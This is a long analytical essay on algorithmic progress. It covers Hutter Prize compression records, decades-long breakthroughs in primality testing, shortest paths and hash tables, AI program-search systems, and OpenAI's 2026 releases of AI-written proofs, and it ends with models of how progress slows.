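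The program can use new probabilities for every letter, provided the decompressor can calculate the same ones. A compressor therefore needs only a predictor and an arithmetic coder. On a long file, the coder already comes within a couple of bits of the ideal total (Greene, 2026, *Compression and Intelligence*), so nearly all further progress has to come from better prediction. Each time a model doubles the probability it gives to the letter that actually comes next, the file shrinks by one bit. A model that treated the four letters above as equally likely would need 14 percent more space than necessary.

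### Why nobody knows the floor for text

In English, the probability of the next letter depends on all the text before it, including the subject. Around 1950, Shannon estimated the entropy of English by asking a person to guess a text one letter at a time, with up to 100 earlier letters in view, and recording the number of guesses each letter took. An identical twin who guessed in the same way could rebuild the text from those numbers, so they carry the same information as the text. From their frequencies, Shannon put the entropy between about 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character, for an alphabet of 26 letters and a space. Mahoney rounds this to about one bit in *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark*.

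Later estimates did not narrow the range much. In 1978 Thomas Cover and Roger King had people bet on the next letter, which shows how confident they are, and estimated about 1.3 bits per character. In 1992 Peter Brown and colleagues at IBM got 1.75 bits from a computer model, using a full set of printable characters. Both figures are upper bounds, because poor predictions can only raise the estimate.

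Entropy also describes a source, whereas a compression contest uses a single file. The limit for a single file is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million digits of pi look random, and a compressor that used only the frequency of each digit would need about 415,000 bytes to store them. A program of a few hundred bytes can calculate them.

No program can compute this limit for every file. If one could, another program could use it to search through all possible files for the first one that no program shorter than a million bytes can print, and then print it. That search program would be far shorter than a million bytes, which is a contradiction. Gregory Chaitin used a similar argument to show that, beyond a certain length, mathematicians cannot even prove that a particular file needs a program that long. Therefore, no large text file will ever have a lower bound like the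 one OpenAI proved for matrix multiplication. If the program must also finish within a fixed time, someone could in principle test every shorter program, but about 2 to the power of 886 million programs are shorter than the current record.

### The rules of the Hutter Prize

The AI researcher Marcus Hutter started the prize to encourage better models of human knowledge. Its first test file was enwik8, the first 100 million bytes of a 3 March 2006 copy of English Wikipedia. In February 2020 the organisers switched to enwik9, the first billion bytes, and raised the fund tenfold to €500,000 (Bowery, 2020, *Hutter Prize Goes Big*). Both files contain formatting codes as well as prose, so Shannon's estimates apply to them only loosely.

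An entry's size is the length of the compressor plus the length of an archive that unpacks itself. Without this rule, a decompressor could contain a copy of Wikipedia. The Hutter Prize rules also prohibit GPUs and limit each program to 10 GB of memory, 100 GB of disk space and 70,000/T hours of running time, where T is the computer's score on a standard speed test. On one of the organisers' machines, the time limit is about 49 hours. An entry must beat the record by at least 1 percent, which earns €5,000. It does not have to work on any other file.

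Most of the winning programs use context mixing. Many small models each estimate the probability that the next bit is 1, one from the last few letters, another from the previous word, another from the longest earlier passage that matches the current one. The program converts each probability p to ln(p / (1 − p)), takes a weighted sum of the results, and converts the sum back to a probability. With weights of 0.8 and 0.4, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 combine to give 0.87. After each bit, the program adjusts the weights in favour of the models that predicted it well.

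### The record since 2006

The sizes and dates below come from the Hutter Prize's *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge*. A character here means a byte. The last column shows the average yearly reduction since the previous record on the same file.

| Date | Program | File | Total size (bytes) | Bits per character | Reduction per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2006 | paq8f (baseline) | enwik8 | 18,324,887 | 1.466 | – |
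| September 2006 | paq8hp5 | enwik8 | 17,073,018 | 1.366 | 13.0% |
| May 2007 | paq8hp12 | enwik8 | 16,481,655 | 1.319 | 5.4% |
| May 2009 | decomp8 | enwik8 | 15,949,688 | 1.276 | 1.6% |
| November 2017 | phda9 | enwik8 | 15,284,944 | 1.223 | 0.5% |
| July 2019 | phda9 1.8 (baseline) | enwik9 | 116,673,681 | 0.933 | – |
| May 2021 | starlit | enwik9 | 115,352,938 | 0.923 | 0.6% |
| July 2023 | fast cmix | enwik9 | 114,156,155 | 0.913 | 0.5% |
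| February 2024 | fx-cmix | enwik9 | 112,578,322 | 0.901 | 2.5% |
| September 2024 | fx2-cmix | enwik9 | 110,793,128 | 0.886 | 2.7% |

Bits per character dropped between 2017 and 2019 because the file changed from enwik8 to the longer enwik9. The same program needs fewer bits per character on enwik9 because it has more text to learn from.

The yearly reduction shrank from 13 percent to 0.5 percent on enwik8 and stayed near that level until 2023, then rose fivefold. Someone extrapolating the trend in 2017 would have expected almost no further improvement. As of late June 2026, the record had not changed since September 2024, and the reduction since July 2023 had averaged about 1 percent a year. New records come at irregular intervals because the organisers recognise only gains of 1 percent or more.

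The number of people working on the problem also changed. Alexander Rhatushnyak won all four prizes on enwik8, and the longest gap between them, from 2009 to 2017, came when a 1 percent gain earned about €500. Since the fund grew, the prizes have gone to four other people. By August 2026 the rate of entries had risen thirtyfold, according to *Semi-automated Judging Assistant* (Bowery, 2026), a post introducing software to help the judges keep up.

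Some of the gains may apply only to the test file, because the Hutter Prize rules allow developers to tune their programs to it. In the *fx2-cmix* entry, for example, Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll changed the order in which the program reads the Wikipedia articles, among other things.

### How much the time limit matters

In June 2021 Knoll submitted a program called cmix-hp. Hutter (2021) replied in the forum thread *HKCP Time* that it was "by any measure" too slow. Matt Mahoney, a member of the prize committee, runs a separate contest on enwik9 with no limits on time or memory. His *Large Text Compression Benchmark* lists cmix-hp at a total of 113.71 million bytes and fast cmix, which took the prize record two years later, at 113.75 million. Over those two years, the official record advanced to a size that a slower program had already reached. The progress was in speed, since fast cmix needed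 about a third less time than cmix-hp by Mahoney's timings.

Since then, developers have kept making their programs faster and using the time saved to improve compression. The 2026 submission *cmix-obias*, which descends from fx2-cmix, made the code 76 percent faster, which left time to run a larger neural network. The 2021 record, starlit, ran for about 50 hours, compared with 23 for the baseline, so part of its 1.1 percent gain came from the longer running time rather than from algorithmic progress.

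Mahoney's benchmark shows what programs can do with more resources. It counts the decompressor but not the compressor, so its total for fx2-cmix is slightly below the prize's. The times come from different machines.

| Program | Total size (million bytes) | Bits per character | Time to compress |
|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 322.6 | 2.58 | 2 minutes |
| mcm | 144.9 | 1.16 | 7 minutes |
| fx2-cmix | 110.4 | 0.883 | 76 hours |
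| cmix v21 | 108.2 | 0.866 | 173 hours |
| NNCP v3.2 | 107.3 | 0.858 | 67 hours, with a GPU |
| tufazip | 105.4 | 0.843 | about a week, with two GPUs |

The context-mixing program cmix v21 has a total 1.9 percent below that of fx2-cmix, but it uses 31 GB of memory, three times what the prize allows. In March 2026 the benchmark leader was NNCP, which predicts with a Transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models. In September, *tufazip* (He, 2026) reached a smaller total than NNCP with another Transformer and took second place. Downing (2026) reported in *One gigabyte of Wikipedia losslessly compressed to 105.39MB* that by 21 November a dozen programs combining neural networks with other methods had better scores than tufazip.

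### Language models and the cost of storing them

Training a large language model to predict the next word fragment minimises the average number of bits an arithmetic coder would need to encode each fragment, so any language model can serve as a compressor. *Nacrith* (Tacconelli, 2026) uses a model with 135 million parameters to compress enwik8 to 11.74 million bytes, or 0.94 bits per character, which is 20 percent smaller than the output of cmix v21.

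That figure leaves out the model. At two bytes per parameter, the model would take up 270 million bytes, nearly three times as much as the uncompressed file. Many files could share one copy of the model, but they would need to contain at least 9 GB of similar text before the savings offset its size. The model was also trained beforehand on a large body of text, which may have included Wikipedia. To test for this, Tacconelli compressed a document published after the model's training data ended and got 0.72 bits per character. Memorisation therefore cannot explain all of the gain, although one document is a small test.

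Tufazip keeps nearly all of its model out of the archive by having the decompressor learn it again. The compressor predicts a piece of text, encodes it, and then adjusts the model's parameters to predict similar text better. The decompressor starts from the same parameters, decodes the piece and makes the same adjustment, so the two models stay identical throughout the file, like the identical twins in Shannon's thought experiment. Because the decompressor repeats all of this learning, unpacking the file also takes a week.

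The model has 163 million parameters by the end, but the archive contains only a small starting version, which He trained beforehand. Its 34 million parameters are compressed into 4.33 million bytes, about one bit each, and these bytes are included in the total of 105.39 million. Knowledge from outside the file therefore helps only if it saves more space than it takes up.

### Entropy or resource limits

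The prize's resource limits explain part of the slow progress. Without them, tufazip reaches a total 4.5 percent below that of fx2-cmix, almost matching the 5 percent fall in the prize record over the five years from 2019. But 4.5 percent is a small gain for so much extra computation, since tufazip's two GPUs can do thousands of times as much arithmetic in a week as one processor core can do in two days. The limits therefore can't be the main reason that each further percent has become so hard to gain.

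Context mixing and Transformers are very different methods, and their best results on enwik9 are within a few percent of each other. This may not mean that they are close to the entropy, because both kinds of program have to learn English and everything else from a single billion-byte file or include prior knowledge that counts toward their total size. Tacconelli's result suggests that extensive prior knowledge makes Wikipedia considerably more predictable than it is for cmix. It is unknown how much of that knowledge a program could store in few enough bytes to reduce the total size.

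Part of the file can't be compressed much. If an article gives a town's population as 4,318 and nothing else in the file helps predict the number, a program needs about 13 bits to encode it, given only that it has at most four digits. This is true however well the program models grammar. When a large part of the file is like this, measuring progress as a percentage of total size understates it. Scaling laws for language models set aside an irreducible loss for the same reason. If the true floor for enwik9 were 90 million bytes, the prize entries since 2019 would have removed 22 percent of the avoidable bytes, or 9 percent if the floor were 50 million. The results from Tufazip and the programs that beat it prove only that the floor is below 105.39 million.

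## Breakthroughs on problems that had long stood still

Compression records have fallen slowly for twenty years. On some other problems, the best known growth rate stayed the same for decades until somebody found a much better one. The table lists five such breakthroughs, all made by people rather than AI.

| Problem | Old growth rate | New growth rate | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing whether a number is prime | b^(c log log b) (1983) | b^7.5 (2002) | 19 |
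| Deciding whether two networks are identical | 2^(c√(n log n)) (1983) | 2^((log n)^c) (2015) | 32 |
| Maximum flow through a sparse network | m^1.5 (1998) | m^(1+ε) for any ε > 0 (2022) | 24 |
| Shortest paths from one point | m + n log n (1987) | m(log n)^(2/3) (2025) | 38 |
| Adding an item to a nearly full hash table | x (1985) | (log x)² (2025) | 40 |

Here b is the number of binary digits, n the number of nodes in a network and m the number of links. In the last row, one in every x slots is empty. The constant c differs from entry to entry, and the flow figures omit logarithmic factors.

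### Testing for primes

Cryptographic programs need large prime numbers. Trying every possible divisor of a b-bit number takes about 2^(b/2) steps, which is far too many for the sizes these programs use. In 1975 Gary Miller found a fast test that was guaranteed to be correct only if an unproved generalised form of the Riemann hypothesis was true. Michael Rabin's version doesn't need that assumption but makes random choices. According to *On a Modification of the Agrawal-Biswas Primality Test* (2018), a number that is not prime passes a round with a probability of at most one quarter. The 1983 method in the table was always correct and relied on no unproved hypothesis, but its running time grew slightly faster than any fixed power of b.

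Agrawal, Kayal and Saxena (2004), in *PRIMES is in P*, proved that a deterministic algorithm can test whether a number is prime in polynomial time, a result they had announced two years earlier. They started from the fact that n is prime exactly when every coefficient in the expansion of (X + 1)ⁿ, except the first and last, is a multiple of n. For n = 5, the coefficients are 1, 5, 10, 10, 5 and 1. For n = 6, they are 1, 6, 15, 20, 15, 6 and 1, and neither 15 nor 20 is a multiple of 6. Checking the coefficients always gives the right answer, but a 1,024-bit number would have about 10³⁰⁸ of them, too many to compute.

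The remedy is to treat Xʳ as 1 for some r, so that the powers wrap around like the hours on a clock and only r totals remain. With r = 4, the six coefficients for n = 5 combine into 6, 6, 10 and 10. Combining coefficients loses information, so some numbers that are not prime now pass. Agrawal and colleagues proved that there is always a suitable r no larger than about b⁵, and that repeating the check with X + 1, X + 2 and so on, for a modest number of values, rules out all non-primes except powers of primes. Powers of primes are easy to detect separately, as are numbers with small factors.

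The new proof used ingredients that were already available. It needs little beyond simple algebra, and Manindra Agrawal and Somenath Biswas had used the same identity in 1999 for a test with random choices. Earlier attempts to remove the randomness had mostly extended Miller's approach with deeper number theory. The missing step was a proof that a short, fixed list of checks could replace the random ones.

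The AKS primality test did not change everyday software. Ignoring constants, it takes b^7.5 steps to test a b-bit number, or about 4 × 10²² steps for 1,024 bits. A later version by Hendrik Lenstra and Carl Pomerance lowers the exponent to 6 but still takes about 10¹⁸ steps. One round of Rabin's randomized test takes about a million. After 40 rounds, the chance that a number that isn't prime has passed is below one in 10²⁴, which is low enough for nearly all users.

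In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's Claude, proved the generalised Riemann hypothesis in the form that Miller's test requires. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, records several successful machine checks of the proof. As PrimePages' *Miller's test* explains, a number n is now certain to be prime if it passes the test for every base up to 2(ln n)². That is about a million bases for a 1,024-bit number, and the total work for a b-bit number grows roughly as b⁴. Miller's test is therefore a better algorithm than the one found in 2002, and it is 27 years older, but until this proof nobody could show that it always worked.

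### Shortest paths without sorting

Edsger Dijkstra's 1959 method finds the shortest distance from a starting point to every other point in a network. It keeps a set of points with provisional distances, repeatedly takes the nearest one, marks its distance as final and updates the distances of its neighbours. Because it takes the points in order of distance, it also sorts them, which takes about n log n steps for n points. *Breaking the Sorting Barrier for Directed Single-Source Shortest Paths* (Duan, Mao and colleagues, 2025) recounts that researchers generally believed this number of steps was unavoidable.

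The belief assumed that an algorithm must sort the points by distance, and few people examined that assumption. A user who asks only for the distances doesn't need the points in order. Bernhard Haeupler and colleagues proved in 2024 that Dijkstra's method is optimal if the answer must include the order. The Bellman–Ford method, also from the 1950s, never sorts the points. It goes through all the links repeatedly, and after k rounds it has the right distance for every point whose shortest path uses at most k links. It is slow on large networks because some shortest paths have many links.

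Duan and colleagues combined Dijkstra's algorithm with Bellman–Ford. When the frontier is large and the program must find all distances below some limit, it runs k rounds of Bellman–Ford outwards from the frontier. This settles every point fewer than k links beyond the frontier. Any point still unsettled must be on a long branch, containing at least k points, that grows from a single frontier point. Branches do not overlap, so there is at most one frontier point with a long branch for every k points in the region. The program drops the rest of the frontier and repeats the procedure over narrower ranges of distance. Most points therefore never go through the slow sorting. The same group had beaten the sorting time in 2023 for networks whose links all run both ways, but only by using random choices.

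For a network of 33 million points, replacing log n with (log n)^(2/3) saves a factor of 2.9 if the constants are equal. The number of rounds, k, is the cube root of log₂ n, rounded down, which is only 2 here.

The new method has a larger constant factor than Dijkstra's. Castro, Clementino and de Freitas (2025), in *Implementation and Experimental Analysis of the Duan et al. (2025) Algorithm*, implemented the new method in C++ and tested it on random networks, grids and US road maps with up to about 10 million points. Dijkstra's method was usually three to four times faster. On random networks with 33 million points, Dijkstra's method took 22 seconds and the new method took 84. The researchers estimate that the new method would be faster only on networks with vastly more than 10⁶⁷ points. They also found a small flaw in the published algorithm, which its inventors confirmed, and fixed it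 without changing the growth rate.

Castro and colleagues ran Dijkstra's method with a binary heap, a simple structure for finding the nearest point, because it is often faster than the Fibonacci heap, which the 1987 growth rate depends on. So practical code had not used the previous theoretical record-holder either.

### Flows, hash tables and identical networks

The maximum flow problem asks how much can pass through a network from one point to another when every link has a limited capacity. For a network with m links, one approach used from 2008 took about √m steps, each of which solved a set of equations for the whole network in roughly m operations. The total grew as roughly m^1.5, the same rate Andrew Goldberg and Satish Rao had reached in 1998 with a different method. In 2021 Yu Gao, Yang Liu and Richard Peng lowered the exponent by 1/328 for sparse networks, a gain of about 4 percent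 for a network with a million links.

A year later Li Chen, Rasmus Kyng and four colleagues lowered the exponent almost to 1. They replaced the few large steps with a huge number of tiny ones, each sending a little flow around a loop, and designed a data structure that finds a good loop without rereading the network. Their method combined continuous optimisation with graph algorithms for changing networks.

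The 2022 method seems to have no published timings on realistic networks. Its data structure adds a factor that grows more slowly than any power of m but can be very large. *Warm-starting Push-Relabel* (2024) describes push-relabel, a method from the 1980s, as often still the standard benchmark for new flow algorithms. A popular version of push-relabel has a worst case of about n²√m, a million times worse than m^1.5 on a network with a million nodes and about as many links. It nevertheless beat its rivals on most types of network in a well-known 1997 comparison. Later practical improvements came from methods such as Dorit Hochbaum's pseudoflow algorithm.

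Hash tables have a different kind of limit, one that depends on how full they are. A program uses a formula to choose a slot for each item, and in an open-addressing table it tries other slots if that one is taken. If one slot in x is free and the tries are random, adding an item takes about x tries. In 1985 Andrew Yao conjectured that no method that puts each item in the first free slot it finds could improve on this. Andrew Krapivin, a student who had not heard of the conjecture, disproved it with Martín Farach-Colton and William Kuszmaul.

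Yao's intuition is natural if the tries are spread evenly over the table. The new method divides the table into sections of decreasing size. To insert an item, it tries a small group of slots in the largest section and moves to the next section if they are all taken, so it never keeps searching a crowded area. There are about log x sections and about log x slots to try in each, so an insertion takes about (log x)² tries. A second method, which may pass over a free slot and leave it for later, needs only about log x tries even for the last items.

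In a table that is 99.9 percent full, the first method reduces 1,000 tries to about 100, ignoring constants. Programmers rarely let a table get that full. Google's widely used design moves to a larger table when about seven-eighths of the slots are taken. At that point x is 8 and (log₂ 8)² is 9, so by the same estimate the method saves no tries.

László Babai's result on the graph isomorphism problem is even further from use. The problem is to decide whether two networks are identical, meaning that relabelling the nodes of one produces the other. Eugene Luks had used the theory of symmetry groups to split the problem into smaller ones, which worked well except on certain highly symmetric cases. Babai showed that those obstacles all come from a single well-understood family, the Johnson graphs, and found a way to handle them. In 2017 Harald Helfgott discovered an error, which Babai repaired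 within days. Helfgott also worked out that the power of log n in the exponent of the running time can be 3.

If the hidden constants are 1 and the logarithms are base 2, the new bound becomes smaller than the old one at about 5.7 million nodes, where both exceed 10^3,400 steps. Practical programs, which date from the early 1980s, solve most real cases quickly, though their methods have much worse guarantees.

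### How often a standstill ends

These five cases cannot show how often long standstills end, because they were chosen for their breakthroughs. Journalists report when a 40-year-old conjecture is disproved but not when a 40-year-old bound lasts another year, so anyone who learns about algorithms from headlines will overestimate the chance of a breakthrough. Estimating that chance requires a list of problems chosen without regard to whether a breakthrough followed.

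The textbook survey by Sherry and Thompson comes closest. Liu's figures imply that about eight of its 113 algorithm families improved in the 2010s and that 41 are not known to be optimal. If all eight are among the 41, then 20 percent of the families with possible room for improvement got a better growth rate in that decade. If all eight became optimal by improving, they must be added to the 41, and the share is 16 percent. The true share would be lower if some of the families counted as optimal are not, which may be the case where the lower bound depended on the refuted Exponential Time Hypothesis.

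If 16 to 20 percent of improvable problems improve each decade, between 52 and 59 percent would go thirty years without any improvement, so a long standstill is common even where a better algorithm exists. For a textbook problem chosen at random, the probability that its best known algorithm is optimal is 64 percent. Learning that the problem has gone thirty years without improvement raises that probability only to about 76 percent.

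This calculation treats all improvable problems as equally likely to see progress in any decade. Some are surely harder than others, and those that have gone longest without progress probably include more of the hard ones, so their chance of improving soon may be well below 16 percent. The count also includes small improvements, and large ones are rarer. Sherry and Thompson estimate that between 1940 and 2019, an algorithm that took n² steps had a 0.5 percent chance each year of being improved to one that took n.

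OpenAI's release of October 2026 is another sample for which the number of problems attempted is known. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), the company gave its model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 groups, equal to roughly 9 percent of the problems. Fortnow's *Open No More* (2026) also puts the share solved at under 10 percent, so even a new and very capable solver left more than 90 percent of the problems unsolved. The sample covers all of mathematics, and OpenAI chose the problems. The figure also comes from one concentrated attempt, so it cannot be converted into a rate per decade.

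The mathematician Andrew Sutherland told Scientific American that once a problem has a reputation for being hard, experts and students might spend less time on it, which can make the difficulty self-fulfilling. Krapivin's ignorance of Yao's conjecture may therefore have been an advantage.

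## What AI search has found in mature problems

People made all five of these breakthroughs. Since 2022, AI systems have also improved algorithms for old problems, in two ways. In program search, a system generates many candidate programs, scores them automatically, and starts the next round from the best ones. In proof writing, a model takes a mathematical question and writes an argument, which may show that a faster algorithm exists. Program search has mostly made existing code a few percent faster. Proof-writing models have lowered growth rates that had stood for decades, but with almost no practical effect so far.

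### How program search works

Yuan, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *FormuEvo*, apply program search to integer programs. The same planning problem can usually be written as several different sets of variables and limits. All have the same best answer, but a solver may take far longer on one than on another. FormuEvo looks for a fast version:

1. A language model writes eight versions of the problem as short programs.
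2. A solver runs each version on 100 small examples. If a version crashes or gives a wrong answer, a model gets one chance to repair it. The typical running time is the score.
3. Another model reads the solver's statistics and suggests why a version is slow. A great deal of branching, for example, may mean that the problem contains many interchangeable parts.
4. The language model uses this diagnosis to write eight new versions, either by combining two good ones or by changing one. The best eight survive, and the process repeats.

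After five rounds, the best version made the solver up to 5.5 times faster. The check in step 2 compares answers only on the examples, so it could miss mistakes on other inputs.

Other systems build an algorithm move by move, as if playing a game. Google DeepMind's AlphaTensor (2022) starts from a three-dimensional table of numbers that describes a matrix product. Each move removes the contribution of one multiplication, and the game ends when only zeros remain, so a game of 47 moves gives a method with 47 multiplications. The system uses reinforcement learning, playing many games and adjusting a neural network to favour moves that led to short games. AlphaDev (2023) builds sorting routines in a similar way, adding one processor instruction per move. AlphaEvolve (2025) works more like FormuEvo, using language models to edit programs for any task that can be scored automatically.

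### The size of the gains

| System | Task | Gain over the previous best |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaTensor (2022) | Multiplying 4-by-4 matrices in two-element arithmetic | 47 multiplications instead of 49 |
| AlphaDev (2023) | Sorting five items | Up to 70% faster |
| AlphaDev (2023) | Sorting more than 250,000 items | 1.7% faster |
| AlphaEvolve (2025) | Multiplying 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers | 48 multiplications instead of 49 |
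| AlphaEvolve (2025) | Matrix code used to train Google's Gemini models | 23% faster |
| AlphaEvolve (2025) | Assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres | 0.7% of computing capacity recovered |
| AlphaEvolve (2026) | The exponent of matrix multiplication | 0.2% fewer steps for a million rows |
| FormuEvo (2026) | Rewriting integer programs | Up to 5.5 times as fast |

The old figure of 49 comes from using Strassen's method twice, since 7 × 7 = 49. AlphaTensor's method relies on two-element arithmetic, where the only numbers are 0 and 1 and 1 + 1 = 0, so it does not work for ordinary numbers. Savings on small matrices grow when a program applies a method to blocks within blocks. For 1,024 × 1,024 matrices, five rounds of the 48-multiplication method take 255 million multiplications instead of 282 million, or 10 percent fewer. This implies an exponent of 2.79, compared with 2.81 for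 Strassen's method and about 2.25 for the best methods now known.

The larger percentages in the table mostly apply to small parts of bigger programs. A library routine uses AlphaDev's code only after it has split a long list into very short pieces, and the splitting takes most of the time. The 23 percent gain in matrix code shortened Gemini's training by only 1 percent, which implies that this code took up about a twentieth of the training time. Recovering 0.7 percent of Google's computing capacity is worth a lot of money, but hardware improves by that much in about nine days at the rate Sherry and Thompson give, 32 percent a year.

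SATLUTION, the system described in *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness*, works on a larger scale, editing whole satisfiability solvers with tens of thousands of lines of code and running them on many formulas after each change. It started from solvers entered in the 2024 competition and produced the versions that beat the 2025 champion on the 2024 problems. The winning combination of 2026 depended on Satsuma, whose main idea people had worked on for decades.

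People soon matched or beat several of the other results. AlphaTensor had reduced the number of multiplications for 5-by-5 matrices in two-element arithmetic from 98 to 96, and within days Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer reached 95. In July 2023, a month after AlphaDev's results appeared, Cassio Neri published a shorter and faster routine for sorting three items. About a month after AlphaEvolve's announcement, Jean-Guillaume Dumas, Clément Pernet and Alexandre Sedoglavic found a method for 4-by-4 matrices that uses 48 multiplications and does not need complex numbers. Abraham Waksman's 1970 method takes only 46, but it requires ab to equal ba. This is true of numbers but not of blocks of a matrix, so a program cannot apply the method repeatedly to larger matrices.

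### Models that write proofs

In August 2026 OpenAI released solutions to ten problems. Nobody had made progress on the main question in any of them for at least a decade. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the tokens needed to find all ten solutions would have cost about $2,000. An AI model produced each argument, people used it to turn the argument into a manuscript, and it then wrote a version in Lean for a computer to check.

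None of the ten results is a faster algorithm, but two concern limits on algorithms. One raises the proven minimum number of operations needed to compute the permanent, a relative of the determinant. The other shows that finding a point in a regular lattice that is close to a given point is hard, even if the answer can be rather inaccurate.

OpenAI's release of 6 October was much larger, with 722 manuscripts in 372 families. Leech and colleagues report that 63 percent of the families fully solve their problem and another 27 percent solve special cases. By that count, about 6 percent of the roughly 4,000 problems posed were fully solved. Fortnow wrote that, if the proofs held up, theoretical computer science had made more progress in a day than in the previous three decades, though none of it brought P versus NP closer to an answer.

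*OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average computation at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro per result, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate cost $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost the same, all 4,000 attempts would have cost between $400,000 and $4 million, or about $1,000 to $11,000 for each family of results. Some results took more computation than average, such as the proof that a large region contains no zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which did not come from the standard procedure. According to TechSpot, OpenAI had earlier spent millions of dollars on a single problem, the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow.

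*Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) reports that about 42 percent of the main results have Lean proofs. Lean guarantees that a proof establishes the formal statement, but someone still has to check that this statement matches the manuscript. *LeanReviewBench* (2026) gives an example from the release in which the manuscript covers only two-dimensional objects of a certain kind, but the formal version omits this condition. OpenAI's documentation acknowledges the difference.

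OpenAI withdrew the three manuscripts within a day of the release. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traces all three withdrawals to one sign error, which invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. By 10 October, known errors had led to these withdrawals and the 14 repairs, affecting about 2 percent of the manuscripts.

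### The faster algorithms in the release

Only a small part of the release concerns faster algorithms. Fortnow lists 40 families in theoretical computer science. Judging by their titles, eight of these improve a running time, about 2 percent of all 372 families. Three of the eight are the results on matrix multiplication, integer multiplication and Fourier transforms. The others concern matching the nodes of a network, estimating how many edits turn one text into another, scheduling jobs on three identical machines, solving certain two-player games, and the subset sum problem. A few more families improve algorithms in other ways, such as by removing the need for random choices. *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* (Moon, 2026) reports that the company added the fast 3-SAT algorithm three weeks later.

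The subset sum problem is to decide whether some of n given numbers add up to a target. Trying every selection takes 2ⁿ steps. In 1974 Ellis Horowitz and Sartaj Sahni split the numbers into two halves, listed the 2^(n/2) possible sums of each half, sorted both lists and looked for a pair that adds up to the target. This takes about 2^(0.5n) steps, and for half a century nobody found an algorithm with a smaller exponent that worked on every input. OpenAI's algorithm takes 2^(0.49n). If the constant factors are equal, this halves the work for 100 numbers and cuts it by a factor of about 1,000 for 1,000 numbers. But 1,000 numbers would still take 2⁴⁹⁰ steps, which is far too many to run.

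The algorithms for matrices, long integers and 3-SAT are no more useful at practical sizes, and the one for Fourier transforms could bring at most a small gain.

### How much room people had left

Program search and a proof-writing model both improved the record for matrix multiplication within about two months in 2026. For matrices with a million rows, program search helped save 0.2 percent of the steps in August, and the proof-writing model then cut the remaining steps to about a fifth. That search could not have found the larger gain because it could only adjust settings within the laser method. A small gain from program search is therefore weak evidence that little room for improvement is left, as is a small gain from human tuning.

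The two methods also have different targets. Program search usually scores candidates by running them, so it rejects any algorithm that is faster only on inputs too large to test. A galactic algorithm is still a good answer to a question about growth rates, because growth rates don't depend on constant factors. This difference explains much of the contrast between small, useful gains and large, impractical ones, which would probably remain if people did the searching. It also means that neither set of results is a good measure of how much faster practical software could become with a new design, such as the neural networks that chess programmers adopted in 2020.

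The small gains on sorting suggest that people had left little room for improvement in that code. AlphaDev's code for sorting three items has 17 instructions, one fewer than the best human version. FormuEvo's gains may be larger because modellers write each integer program for one purpose and rarely tune it as thoroughly as a library routine. Room for improvement can also reappear in one part of a program when developers change another. Yuan and colleagues note that extra constraints experts once recommended can now slow a solver down by interfering with its own simplifications.

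People had left a great deal of room to improve growth rates, and known methods were enough for some of those improvements. Xie examined 38 prominent families from the October release and found that many proofs applied established results in new settings. One used a 1983 theorem about a certain type of map to settle a question about infinite groups. Other proofs, such as the one for the Unique Games Conjecture, introduced devices that Xie found no precedent for. The 1987 batch of matrix products showed that a field can have most of the ideas needed for a better algorithm for decades without anyone combining them.

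The first AI proof has often left room for improvement. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that mathematicians substantially improved on the result within weeks. Other people improved on OpenAI's integer multiplication algorithm within six days.

The model did not solve roughly 3,600 of the problems. If it spent about three hours on each, as it did on the average success, these failures are only weak evidence that solutions are far away. The model found eight faster algorithms, but calculating its success rate at improving algorithms would require knowing how many of the 4,000 problems called for one.

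Some results in the release show that people had already found methods with the best possible guarantees. Suppose a museum wants a guard at one or both ends of every corridor, using as few guards as possible. A simple method is to pick any unguarded corridor, post guards at both ends, and repeat until none is left. The corridors picked never share an end, so even the best arrangement needs a different guard for each, and the simple method uses at most twice the minimum. OpenAI proved that guaranteeing any fixed factor below two is NP-hard, which means that no polynomial-time algorithm can do it unless P equals NP. OpenAI also proved the same kind of limit for Max-Cut, the problem of dividing a network into two parts with as many links as possible between them. The best guarantee for Max-Cut dates from the mid-1990s, when Michel Goemans and David Williamson found a method that achieves at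 least 87.8 percent of the maximum.

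## Gradual and sudden slowdowns compared

When progress slows, the gains may keep shrinking until almost nothing is left, or the field may be in a flat stretch between large, irregular gains. Both patterns can fit the same record to date, but they imply different forecasts.

### Two models of a slowdown

Progress in mixed-integer programming has slowed recently and has no known limit, so the field is a good test of both models. Better software made solvers about 3.1 times faster from 2015 to 2019 and about 1.8 times faster from 2019 to 2023. On a logarithmic scale, the second gain is about half the first. The smooth model assumes that each later four-year gain is again half the one before, so future gains (1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on of the latest one) add up to one more gain of that size. Compared with 2023, solvers would be about 1.6 times faster in 2033 and never more than 1.8 times faster.

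This limit exists only if the gains shrink by a constant ratio. Suppose efficiency doubles in a field's first decade and rises by half a doubling, or 41 percent, in its second. A constant ratio implies a quarter of a doubling, or 19 percent, in the third. But the gains might instead follow the series 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The third decade would then bring a third of a doubling, or 26 percent, and efficiency could rise without end because the series has no finite total. Few measurements of algorithmic progress are accurate enough to distinguish a 19 percent gain from a 26 percent gain.

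In the step model, a large gain is equally likely every year, no matter how long ago the last one occurred. Integer-programming solvers had one jump of about tenfold between 1991 and 2023. At a rate of one jump in 32 years, the chance of another within ten years is 27 percent. A decade without a large gain is therefore the most likely outcome under both models, but the step model leaves a fair chance of one.

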